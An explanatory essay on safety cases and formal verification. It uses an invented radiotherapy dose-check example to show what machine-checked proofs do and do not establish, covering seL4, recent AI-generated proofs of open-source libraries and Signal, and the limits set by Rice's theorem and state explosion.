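# Safety cases and the limits of proving software safe

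## What a safety case claims

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough to put to a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write them for nuclear reactors, oil platforms, railways, military equipment and medical devices, and a regulator must often accept the case before operation may begin. Much of this equipment now depends on software, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program is correct, which nobody can do for a weld or a valve. How much such a proof helps to show that the system is safe depends on what the case has to claim.

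Two definitions of a safety case recur in the field. Bishop and Bloomfield's *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (1995) gives the one that their London consultancy, Adelard, uses. It describes a safety case as a body of evidence, set down in documents, that supplies "a convincing and valid argument" for the system being adequately safe in a given application and environment. British Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe", also for a given application and environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats this second definition.

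The change of noun makes some difference. A collection of test reports that includes an argument might meet Adelard's definition, whereas under the Ministry's the argument is the safety case and the reports support it. The defence standard also drops the word "adequately", but the Ministry still accepts some risk. Its guidance asks project teams to show that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable".

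### How safe is adequately safe

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote *ALARP "at a glance"* mainly for its new staff. The guide defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. Engineers who write safety cases mostly use the word more narrowly, for a system state that can lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, combined with how serious that harm would be.

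Many engineers multiply likelihood by severity. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of one death then counts the same as a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a hundred deaths, since both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year. The product is convenient for ranking hazards, but it hides a difference that people care about, and the HSE tells staff who deal with high hazards that they may also need to consider how the public feels about a risk. American aviation regulators keep likelihood and severity separate. They require failures with worse consequences to be rarer, and a failure that could prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the working life of a whole aircraft type.

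"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is the British test for how much risk may remain. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The HSE gives the examples that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

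The ALARP test therefore favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. Ordinary analysis calls for a precaution when it costs less than the money value of the risk it removes. ALARP calls for the precaution until its cost exceeds that value by some multiple, which grows with the size of the initial risk. The HSE offers no simple formula for setting the multiple. In most workplaces, inspectors avoid the calculation and compare the precautions with established good practice, but a new technology may have no established practice, and then the costs and risks have to be weighed from first principles.

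Some risk remains even when the test is met. The HSE says that harm will sometimes follow from a risk that was ALARP, so a single accident does not by itself refute a safety case, though it is a good reason to reopen one. It is also unsettled who decides what risk is tolerable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for the tolerability of risk. In the UK government's reply, also titled *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the present framework.

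Because the claim is also limited to a given application and a given environment, no part can be called safe on its own. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, accept that a bought-in component may do "what it says on the tin", but hold that its safety depends on where it operates. In a system that only advises its user, late answers may do no harm, but inaccurate ones could. Neighbouring components also matter, because a program whose own function has no bearing on safety can still disturb a critical program that shares its processor.

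### From rules to arguments

For a long time, safety laws specified both the danger and the remedy. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the modern safety case back to such laws and grants that they work when people apply them diligently. Their weakness is that each rule is written in response to an accident that has already happened.

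In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens advised the British government to take a different approach. Those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and the law should set goals, with controls in proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. That year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before they came into force, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community, building on the British draft, made a "safety report" compulsory. In the nuclear industry, British engineers had already been writing safety cases for reactor designs since the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation in 1965 required them to.

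Offshore oil kept the old system, which the Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991) describes as one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspectors. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha platform started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. According to the energy secretary's account in Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament's debates, Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the underlying causes were poor communication and weak management control, neither of which a checklist of equipment catches very well.

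Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should assess its own installation and submit a safety case covering its management of safety, its control of major hazards, and the refuge and escape routes for the crew. He also recommended that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and that the regulations should mainly set goals. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE's evaluation of the new regime.

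According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. This before-and-after comparison is encouraging, but in the same period the government also brought in new rules on emergency shutdown valves, moved offshore safety to the HSE and recruited more inspectors, so nobody can credit the whole fall to safety cases.

Software entered safety cases through the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s Britain was considering replacing its gas-cooled reactor design with an American pressurised water reactor, in which computers performed more functions, including emergency shutdown. A safety case at that time was a narrative about the design and the reasons for it, and the engineers found no good way to account for a computer in such a narrative. A pump wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a program does not wear out and, as Bishop and Bloomfield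 observe, all its faults are design faults. The engineers responded with the "structured" safety case, which had to include an explicit argument for why the evidence met the goals.

In practice, safety cases have not always made their arguments explicit. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases in 1995, often found a convincing argument, but only after annotating and cross-referencing the documents. British defence procurement moved to explicit arguments in January 2005, when a new issue of Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes, according to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Civil aviation has only partly made this change. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but do not explain how meeting them establishes safety. Since 2011, however, they have accepted an explicit argument as one way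 for a developer to justify an alternative method.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept, such as "the reactor shuts down when its temperature passes 500 degrees". Evidence is the facts offered to support the claim, such as test results, analyses, proofs and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree, with the claim of safety at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches.

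Rushby writes each step in the logical form "if the premises p1, p2, ..., pn are all true, then the claim c holds." True premises guarantee the claim in a *deductive* step but only make it very likely in an *inductive* one. Most steps in real safety cases are inductive, because knowledge of a system and its surroundings always has gaps. The people who wrote early structured cases knew this and did not expect the whole case to amount to a proof.

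Bishop and Bloomfield sort arguments into three kinds by the rules of inference they use. A deterministic argument shows that some hazardous behaviour cannot occur, given a model of the world; their example is a chemical plant that never holds enough of two substances for an explosion. A probabilistic argument combines numbers, such as the failure rates of components. A qualitative argument appeals to good practice, such as compliance with a standard. Adelard's engineers later said that, other things being equal, they prefer the three kinds in that order.

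Two notations for drawing the tree are widely used: Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. In GSN a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" breaks it into smaller goals, a "solution" is the evidence, and further boxes hold context and assumptions. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, gives a pattern whose top goal is that a system is acceptably safe to operate. This goal is broken into three others: the safety requirements are valid, all identified hazards occur at acceptably low rates, and engineers have traced each requirement through development to its evidence. The two notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. They differ more in how people use them, since CAE users tend to write long justifications for each step and GSN users rely mainly on the diagram.

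### A radiotherapy machine

In an invented example, a hospital treats tumours with a radiation beam and intends to give each patient 2 gray per session (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose, one joule per kilogram). Staff load several hundred settings, which cover the beam's energy and angle, the positions of the metal leaves that shape it, the patient's measurements, and the machine's calibration constants. The software uses these settings to compute the beam's strength and duration. The hazard is a beam that is too strong or stays on too long. The machine has no separate device that measures the dose and shuts off the beam.

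The top claim is that no session gives a patient more than 3 gray. Three smaller claims support it:

1. The computation claim. For every combination of settings that the machine accepts, the beam computed by the software has a predicted dose of at most 2.5 gray. Tests could support this, and so could a proof.
2. The data claim. The measurements and constants among the settings are those of this patient and this machine. The evidence is a second person's check of the entries and a calibration reading each morning.
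3. The delivery claim. With true data, the patient receives at most 1.2 times the predicted dose. Physicists support this with measurements of the beam in a tank of water and an analysis of how the hardware can fail.

Let s be the settings, P(s) the predicted dose, and D(s, e) the dose the patient actually receives under outside conditions e, including the state of the hardware and the patient's position. The computation claim gives P(s) ≤ 2.5 for every accepted s. The data and delivery claims together give D(s, e) ≤ 1.2 × P(s) for every e in the stated environment. Combining the three claims gives D(s, e) ≤ 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 for every accepted s and every e in that environment.

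The step is deductive, but its premises are uncertain. A second person's check misses some wrong entries, and no set of water-tank measurements covers every session. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest keeping the exact argument, stating the assumption it needs, and calculating separately how likely the assumption is to fail. In their example, a plant is safe provided that at least two feed pumps are available, and the chance of losing the pumps qualifies the claim. For the radiotherapy machine, an accurate top claim would be that no session exceeds 3 gray while the data and the hardware are within their limits, together with an estimate of how often they fall outside those limits. The ALARP test is used to decide whether that estimate is low enough.

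The wording of the claim also determines what the case leaves out. A patient whose first session goes unrecorded might get a second on the same day, for a total of 4 gray, without either session exceeding the limit. A beam too weak to destroy the tumour would also satisfy the top claim, as would a machine that never switches on. If the hospital later wants to give some patients 8 gray in a single session, the old case doesn't cover them, and someone must make a new case for that application.

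### Correct and safe

Software is correct when it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, but its safety depends on what happens to the patient.

Suppose the specification of the radiotherapy machine requires it to run the beam for the full computed time after any interruption, and the programmers implement this rule exactly. The power dips when a session is nine-tenths done and the patient has already received 1.8 gray. The machine restarts and delivers another 2 gray, for a total of 3.8. The session is unsafe, even though the program correctly implements its specification and the predicted dose never rises above 2 gray.

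Suppose the specification requires the software to round the dose to the nearest hundredth of a gray, and the program always rounds down. This fault shows up in about half of all sessions, but its only effect is that some patients receive up to a hundredth of a gray less than they should, which harms nobody.

Bishop and Bloomfield use a simple model to explain why so many faults end like the rounding one. A fault does nothing until an input triggers it and it produces a wrong value. Later computation may correct that value, or a fail-safe design may turn it into a harmless stop, so only some triggered faults lead to danger. The inputs that reach a fault depend on how people use the system, so a change of use can make a fault that never mattered before occur often.

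Aviation offers some evidence that correct software can be unsafe in practice. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems built in software. In the aviation industry, safety analysis of the aircraft produces the requirements, and the software team then shows that its program implements them. The top claim of a software case is therefore usually correctness, and the claim of safety belongs to the case for the whole system.

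### Where a proof could enter

In the radiotherapy case, a proof would clearly belong under the computation claim. Formal verification, or machine-checked mathematical proof, could in principle establish that the predicted dose stays at or below 2.5 gray for every accepted combination of several hundred settings, whereas tests can only sample those combinations. Adelard's engineers list formal proof first among their examples of deterministic argument. Someone would first have to write the dose model, the accepted settings and the limit as mathematics.

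The top claim needs much more support. Somebody has to measure the beam, calibrate the machine and check whose measurements are in the file. In Weaver and colleagues' pattern, a proof can show that the software satisfies a requirement, but other work has to show that the requirement is right and that the requirements together cover every hazard to which the software can contribute. The Ministry of Defence wants every safety case to include, at a minimum, evidence of this and evidence that the people in key roles were competent. A hazard analysis should identify requirements such as a rule for interrupted sessions. If the analysts miss that rule, a proof of the computation claim will still succeed.

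## What a formal proof of software establishes

A formal proof of software shows that a mathematical model of a program satisfies its specification for every input the model allows. How much a hospital learns about its radiotherapy machine from such a proof therefore depends on how closely the model matches the machine.

### From a rule to a checked theorem

One small part of the radiotherapy software is enough to show the steps. Before each session, the program multiplies the beam's dose rate by the time the beam will stay on, and permits the session only if the product is no more than a set limit. The processor works in whole numbers, so the programmers count dose in tenths of a milligray, which makes the limit of 2.5 gray equal to 25,000 units. A beam that delivers 100 units per second for 200 seconds gives 20,000 units, or 2 gray.

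Someone first has to write the specification. Let r be the rate and t the time in seconds, and let permit(r, t) be true when the program allows the session. The specification is:

For all r and t that the machine accepts, if permit(r, t) is true, then r × t ≤ 25,000.

The next step is to describe the program mathematically. Here it is enough to define permit(r, t) as true exactly when r × t ≤ 25,000, where r and t are ordinary integers. A real program also needs a description of the memory and of what each instruction does. Engineers usually write that description once for a whole programming language or processor, and a tool then translates each program into those terms.

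The derivation starts from the assumption that permit(r, t) is true. By the definition, r × t ≤ 25,000, which is what the specification requires. The argument depends on nothing else about r and t, so it holds for every pair of values. This proof takes one line. Proofs of real programs can run to millions of lines, but each line still has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

Finally, a program called a proof checker confirms that every line does follow. It can be small, because it doesn't have to find the proof. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, a short section of code called the kernel does the checking, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two older systems, Isabelle and Rocq, also rely on a small kernel. The checker examines only the steps, so it doesn't matter who wrote them. Kleppmann (2025),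 in *Prediction*, concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for large language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### An overdose that passes the check

The proof above is valid, but the machine can still give an overdose. Suppose the processor stores whole numbers, including negative ones, in 16 bits, so each must be between −32,768 and 32,767. When a product is too large, the processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which amounts to subtracting 65,536 until the result is in range.

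A staff member enters a rate of 300 and a time of 200 seconds. The true product is 60,000, or 6 gray. The processor computes 60,000 − 65,536 = −5,536, which is below the limit of 25,000, so the program permits the session.

Testers could easily miss this. A careful tester would try an overdose, perhaps a rate of 300 for 100 seconds. That product is 30,000, which still fits in 16 bits, so the program correctly refuses the session. It refuses every product from 25,001 to 32,767, slightly above the limit, but permits every product from 32,768 to 90,536, which corresponds to doses between about 3.3 and 9 gray.

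Attempting the proof with an accurate model of the machine reveals the fault. Let wrap(x) be the value that the processor stores for x. In the program, permit(r, t) is true exactly when wrap(r × t) ≤ 25,000. Deriving r × t ≤ 25,000 from this requires wrap(r × t) = r × t, which holds for positive numbers only if the product is at most 32,767. Nothing in the program guarantees that limit, so the derivation fails. No other derivation can succeed, because the pair 300 and 200 is a counterexample.

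The programmers can repair the rule by dividing instead of multiplying. For any rate r of at least 1, let q be 25,000 ÷ r, rounded down. The new program permits the session only if t ≤ q. Every number involved now fits in 16 bits. If t ≤ q, then r × t ≤ r × q ≤ 25,000, because q was rounded down, so the same specification now holds on the 16-bit machine. The first proof was also correct, but it applied to a processor with unlimited integers, which the hospital's machine does not have.

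### Searching states and deducing from invariants

Engineers have two main ways of proving such properties. In model checking, a program searches the states that a system can reach. Suppose the beam must be off whenever the treatment room door is open. The state consists of whether the door is open, whether the beam is on, and whether a request to start is waiting, so there are eight possible states. The search begins with the door closed, the beam off and no request, adds every state that one step can produce, and continues from those until it finds no new states.

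If the software checks the door when it accepts a request but not when it switches the beam on, the search will find a sequence in which the operator presses start, a colleague opens the door, and the beam comes on. The model checker prints this sequence, and the programmers can replay it. If the search ends without reaching a forbidden state, the property holds in the model, and nobody has had to devise a proof. However, each additional setting or component multiplies the number of states.

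Theorem proving uses deduction, often from an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the machine delivers its dose in pulses. The software keeps a running total d and fires the next pulse, of size p, only if d + p ≤ 25,000. The invariant is d ≤ 25,000, which holds at the start because d is 0. If a pulse fires, the new total is d + p, which the software has already checked is at most 25,000. If no pulse fires, d stays the same. The invariant therefore holds after any number of pulses, and there is no need to search through the possible sequences. (On the 16-bit processor, p would also have to be at most 7,767, so that the sum never wraps.) In a large program, much of the work is finding invariants that are strong enough.

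### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything people must accept without proof before they can rely on a theorem about software. It always includes the specification. If someone had typed 250,000 instead of 25,000 in both the program and the specification, the proof would succeed and the machine would permit 25 gray.

A Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem, according to *AXLE* (2026), which describes tools for checking Lean proofs. The file might prove a weaker version of the theorem, or add a new axiom that makes it easy to prove. AXLE's stricter tool therefore takes the intended statements from a separate file and accepts a proof only if it matches them. The tool assumes that the kernel checked every earlier definition in the normal way, so someone could still get an invalid proof accepted by adding an unchecked definition.

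The machine model is also in the trusted base, as the overflow shows. If the proof is about source code, so is the compiler, which translates that code into the instructions that run. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent took known bugs in LLVM, the compiler machinery behind the Rust language, and tried to write valid Rust programs that trigger them. The researchers kept the cases in which running the program confirmed the wrong translation. Engineers can avoid trusting an ordinary compiler by using one with its own proof, such as the C compiler CompCert, or by proving properties of the compiled program directly. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI coding agents helped move CompCert into Lean in six weeks.

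The checker may have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that in summer 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and as Hindustan Times notes, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Checker bugs are therefore one of the smaller worries for anyone who runs more than one version.

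Tests remain useful for the parts of a system that a proof takes on trust. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for proofs about small programs that users load into the Linux operating system. Its developers ran it on about 64 million deliberately damaged inputs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. They argued that such tests add nothing to the proof but do test what it depends on, including the real compiler and memory.

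### seL4

The best-known proof of a working program is that of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between other programs. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof, checked in Isabelle, that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. In the model used for the proof, the kernel can never crash or perform an unsafe operation. The specification also made later proofs easier. For example, the team could examine it instead of the code to show that every call to the kernel eventually finishes.

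In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010) describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. They assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, all written by hand. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of C verified. The group puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, although this includes designing and writing the kernel, and research and tools that a second project could reuse.

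The team later reduced the assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the compiled kernel correctly implements the C code, along with proofs about who may access what. According to microkerneldude, a blog written from inside the project, proving the compiled code correct also removes the risk that the kernel's developers and the compiler's developers understood C differently. The proofs still assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The developers also warned that their proof did not make the kernel secure for every purpose, since the specification might be too coarse to show information leaking through hidden channels.

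At this cost, proof made sense for a small kernel that much else would depend on. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, hoped it would help give assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. Proof remained far too expensive for most ordinary programs.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about much more ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for automatically testing open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

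The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. For each library, programmers had already written *harnesses*, short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library and stop with an error if something goes wrong. A fuzzer runs a harness on as many generated inputs as time permits, looking for one that makes it fail. Claude turned the harnesses into mathematical specifications and tried to prove that they never fail. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, says that Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses and that Rocq checked them.

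*Pre-QED* (2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same method, which it calls OSS-Verify. Many harnesses check for more than crashes. One might compress some data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails then also shows that the library returns the data intact. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, but the checker verifies them, so people need to review almost none of them. They do need to review the harness and the models of the processor and operating system.

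The project's proofs exposed some bugs that are hard to find by testing. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes, with more than 2 gigabytes of memory in use. Another bug, closely related to the overflow in the radiotherapy machine, could let a counter drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its permitted memory. According to РБК-Украина, the project found hundreds of hidden bugs, and Claude repaired faults and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

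Anthropic stresses that the results hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The proofs cover programs that run as a single thread, have all their libraries built in, and are compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, in a model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors. A company that compiles the same library for one of those gets a different binary, to which the theorem does not apply, although a successful proof for the RISC-V version is still good evidence about the shared source code.

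*Pre-QED* notes that a proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, so it may not cover a program that calls the library's functions in a different order. The paper also expresses doubt that harnesses written for fuzzing describe the environment well enough for a proof. It lists the cost of generating proofs among the things that must still come down, and Anthropic expects better models and reuse of proofs to lower that cost.

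Harnesses are attractive because they need no new specification, but they often check very little. The radiotherapy program does not crash when 60,000 becomes −5,536, so if its harness checked only for crashes, the faulty version could pass with a complete and valid proof.

### Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had proved properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. The team worked on libsignal, Signal's own library, wrapped in a small amount of code so that it could run as a program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says that the proof is about the program as compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design common in phones, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

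The properties concern secrecy and authentication, both when two people first agree on a secret key and as their devices keep replacing it afterwards. For example, if an attacker briefly gets into a device, earlier messages should stay secret, and later ones should become secret again. Users would recognise these goals, which are much harder to state than the absence of a crash.

DeepMind's researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into mathematics, and human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect this reasoning to the individual machine instructions. Finally, the agents audited the work and marked about one per cent of the code for people to recheck. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026)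 quotes the researchers as saying that all this took four weeks.

Libnanews' *Signal* puts the trusted part at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. This is only 0.4 per cent of the Lean code but about three times as long as seL4's C code. A mistake in it could make the theorem mean something the team did not intend. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions behave as specified, so it would not reveal a weakness in them. It does not cover the whole Signal app or the phone that runs it.

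The team tested its specifications by restoring two bugs that Signal had already fixed to a separate copy of the code. In both cases, according to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. The two proofs show that the specifications are strong enough to exclude at least these two faults. But the researchers knew about both faults beforehand, so the test is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought of.

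The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report, adds that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster. DeepMind did the work for free and has not disclosed its cost. The four weeks it took are therefore a fair measure of how quickly a well-prepared team can now work, but they don't indicate what another company would have to pay.

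### What became cheap

Other projects give a better idea of the price. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. It estimates an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust code, with large differences between algorithms and between AI models. At that rate, verifying a program as long as the verified part of seL4 would cost some tens of thousands of dollars. This is a rough estimate, since an operating system kernel is probably harder to verify than cryptographic code, but it is far less than 25 person-years of work would cost.

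AI agents have since worked on a kernel as well. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. The project took 102 days, and agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, six times the length of the original seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of achievement, since AI-written proofs tend to be wordier than human ones. The agents also wrote over 12,000 lines of test code to compare the processor model with a reference implementation, because the model still needed evidence of its own.

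The saving is smaller where a proof needs new ideas. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports on Ilya Sergey's proof about the part of the Move programming language that controls references to data. With Claude's help, he finished the proof in 27 working days, when he would have expected it to take five or six months. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but the new proof strategies still required human insight.

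Deciding what to prove has not become easier in the same way. An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of the difference. Researchers took 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was supposed to follow, and asked Claude to find them by attempting informal proofs, which no checker examined. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule and eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. AI agents doing ordinary code review found 20 bugs when given the rule and 11 when not.

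These numbers probably overstate the difficulty somewhat. The researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke, so Claude also learned where to look, and nobody has such a hint about an unknown bug. Still, the result of eight out of 21 shows that AI models can already guess a fair number of the rules that programmers had in mind, provided that the code gives enough clues. They have much less to go on when the requirement never reached the code. Similarly, Metz writes of security in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use a program.

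Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. He told Wired, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports, that this would be like letting it sit exams it had set for itself. He thinks AI could help draft the specifications, with people reviewing them. For the radiotherapy machine, the reviewer would need to know some physics and hospital routine as well as logic. A proof checker can confirm that r × t never exceeds 25,000, but a person has to notice that the rate is in tenths of a milligray per second and that the hospital's older machine reports it per minute.

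## Why more settings and components make proof harder

The dose check has only two inputs, a rate and a time, but the computation claim in the radiotherapy case covers several hundred settings. People doubt that a proof can cover so many, partly because of the number of combinations and partly because of some famous theorems about what computers cannot decide, though these theorems rule out less than they seem to.

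### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program p and checks whether p would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

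Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. He considered properties of the set of numbers that a program can output. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its set has that property.

For example, the dose limit requires that no output be above 25,000. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w and, if M stops, outputs 30,000. This program breaks the limit if M stops, and otherwise outputs nothing and stays within it. An algorithm that could check the limit for every program could therefore be used to determine whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do in general. To show the same for a different property, we can have the new program imitate another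 program once M stops, chosen so that it has the property if a silent program lacks it, or lacks the property if a silent program has it.

Rice showed that the theorem's conclusion holds even for programs that always finish their calculation, as most safety software does. A small change to the construction shows why. Given a number n, the new program runs M on w for n steps, then outputs 30,000 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program always finishes, and it breaks the limit for some n if and only if M stops on w.

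The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. Rice added that there would be "special methods for particular functions", and the proof of the repaired dose rule is one of them. A verification tool can also succeed on many programs and give no answer for the rest, or reject some correct programs.

Programmers can write programs in ways that make proof easier. For example, they can keep any program's output within a limit of 25,000 by adding a last step that replaces every higher output with 0. The proof then only has to examine that step, even though it may be impossible to find out whether the original program kept to the limit. Programming languages can also help. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter about improving safety standards, mentions SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, as a way to eliminate whole classes of run-time errors. These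 include division by zero and overflows like the one in the dose check.

Rice's theorem has nothing to do with the number of settings. Consider a program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The program has one input, no settings and only a few lines, but nobody has managed to prove that it always stops. (That it does is the Collatz conjecture.)

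### Real computers are finite

Turing and Rice assumed a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so in principle an algorithm can decide whether a program on it stops. The algorithm runs the program and records every state. If a state occurs twice and nothing outside has changed, the program will repeat the same loop forever.

Checking a program's possible states one at a time is rarely practical. One kilobyte of memory contains 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Each extra bit doubles the number. Engineers call this growth state explosion.

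A proof does not have to check states one at a time. Rushby (2010) points out in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* that a finite formula can represent an infinite set of states. For example, x < y stands for every pair of numbers in which the first is smaller. Many tools now turn a question about a program into one long formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make the formula true. For the treatment room door, the formula would state that s₀ is a starting state, that each of the states s₁ to sₖ follows from the one before, and that the beam is on while the door is open in at least one of these states. Any values the solver finds describe an accident, and if none exist, no accident can happen within k steps. To cover runs of any length, the engineer also uses the solver to show that a run of k safe states always leads to another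 safe state.

Rushby wrote in 2010 that handling 10³⁰⁰ states in this way was routine, but that SAT solvers are fast only "most of the time". The problem they solve is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas. When automatic methods fail, engineers can guide the proof by hand, use a simpler model or prove a weaker property. It is hard to predict from the number of states which problems will need these steps.

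### Three hundred switches

Each on/off setting doubles the number of variants of a system, just as each bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A system with 300 such settings therefore has 2³⁰⁰ variants, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that had checked a billion variants every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷. Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, there are still too many variants to cover if each needs its own proof.

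The strongest reply is that one proof can cover every variant. Mathematically, a setting is another input, and the proof of the dose rule already holds "for all r and t". If the machine divides its beam into 300 narrow beams, each with a shutter, and opening shutter i adds aᵢ units to the dose, where aᵢ is never negative, then the dose is largest when every shutter is open. Checking that a₁ + a₂ + ... + a₃₀₀ ≤ 25,000 would therefore prove that all 2 × 10⁹⁰ variants keep to the limit. Another shutter would double the number of variants but add only one term to the sum.

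This proof works because each shutter adds the same dose whatever the others do. A little interaction is still manageable. Suppose the shutters come in separate groups of ten, and each shutter's effect depends only on the other nine in its group. Each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and there are 30 groups, so the engineer calculates 30,720 cases, takes the largest dose from each group and adds these 30 numbers. With groups of 30, there are about 10 billion cases. If every shutter can alter the effect of every other, there is a single group of 300, and the calculation again requires 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases unless somebody finds another pattern to exploit.

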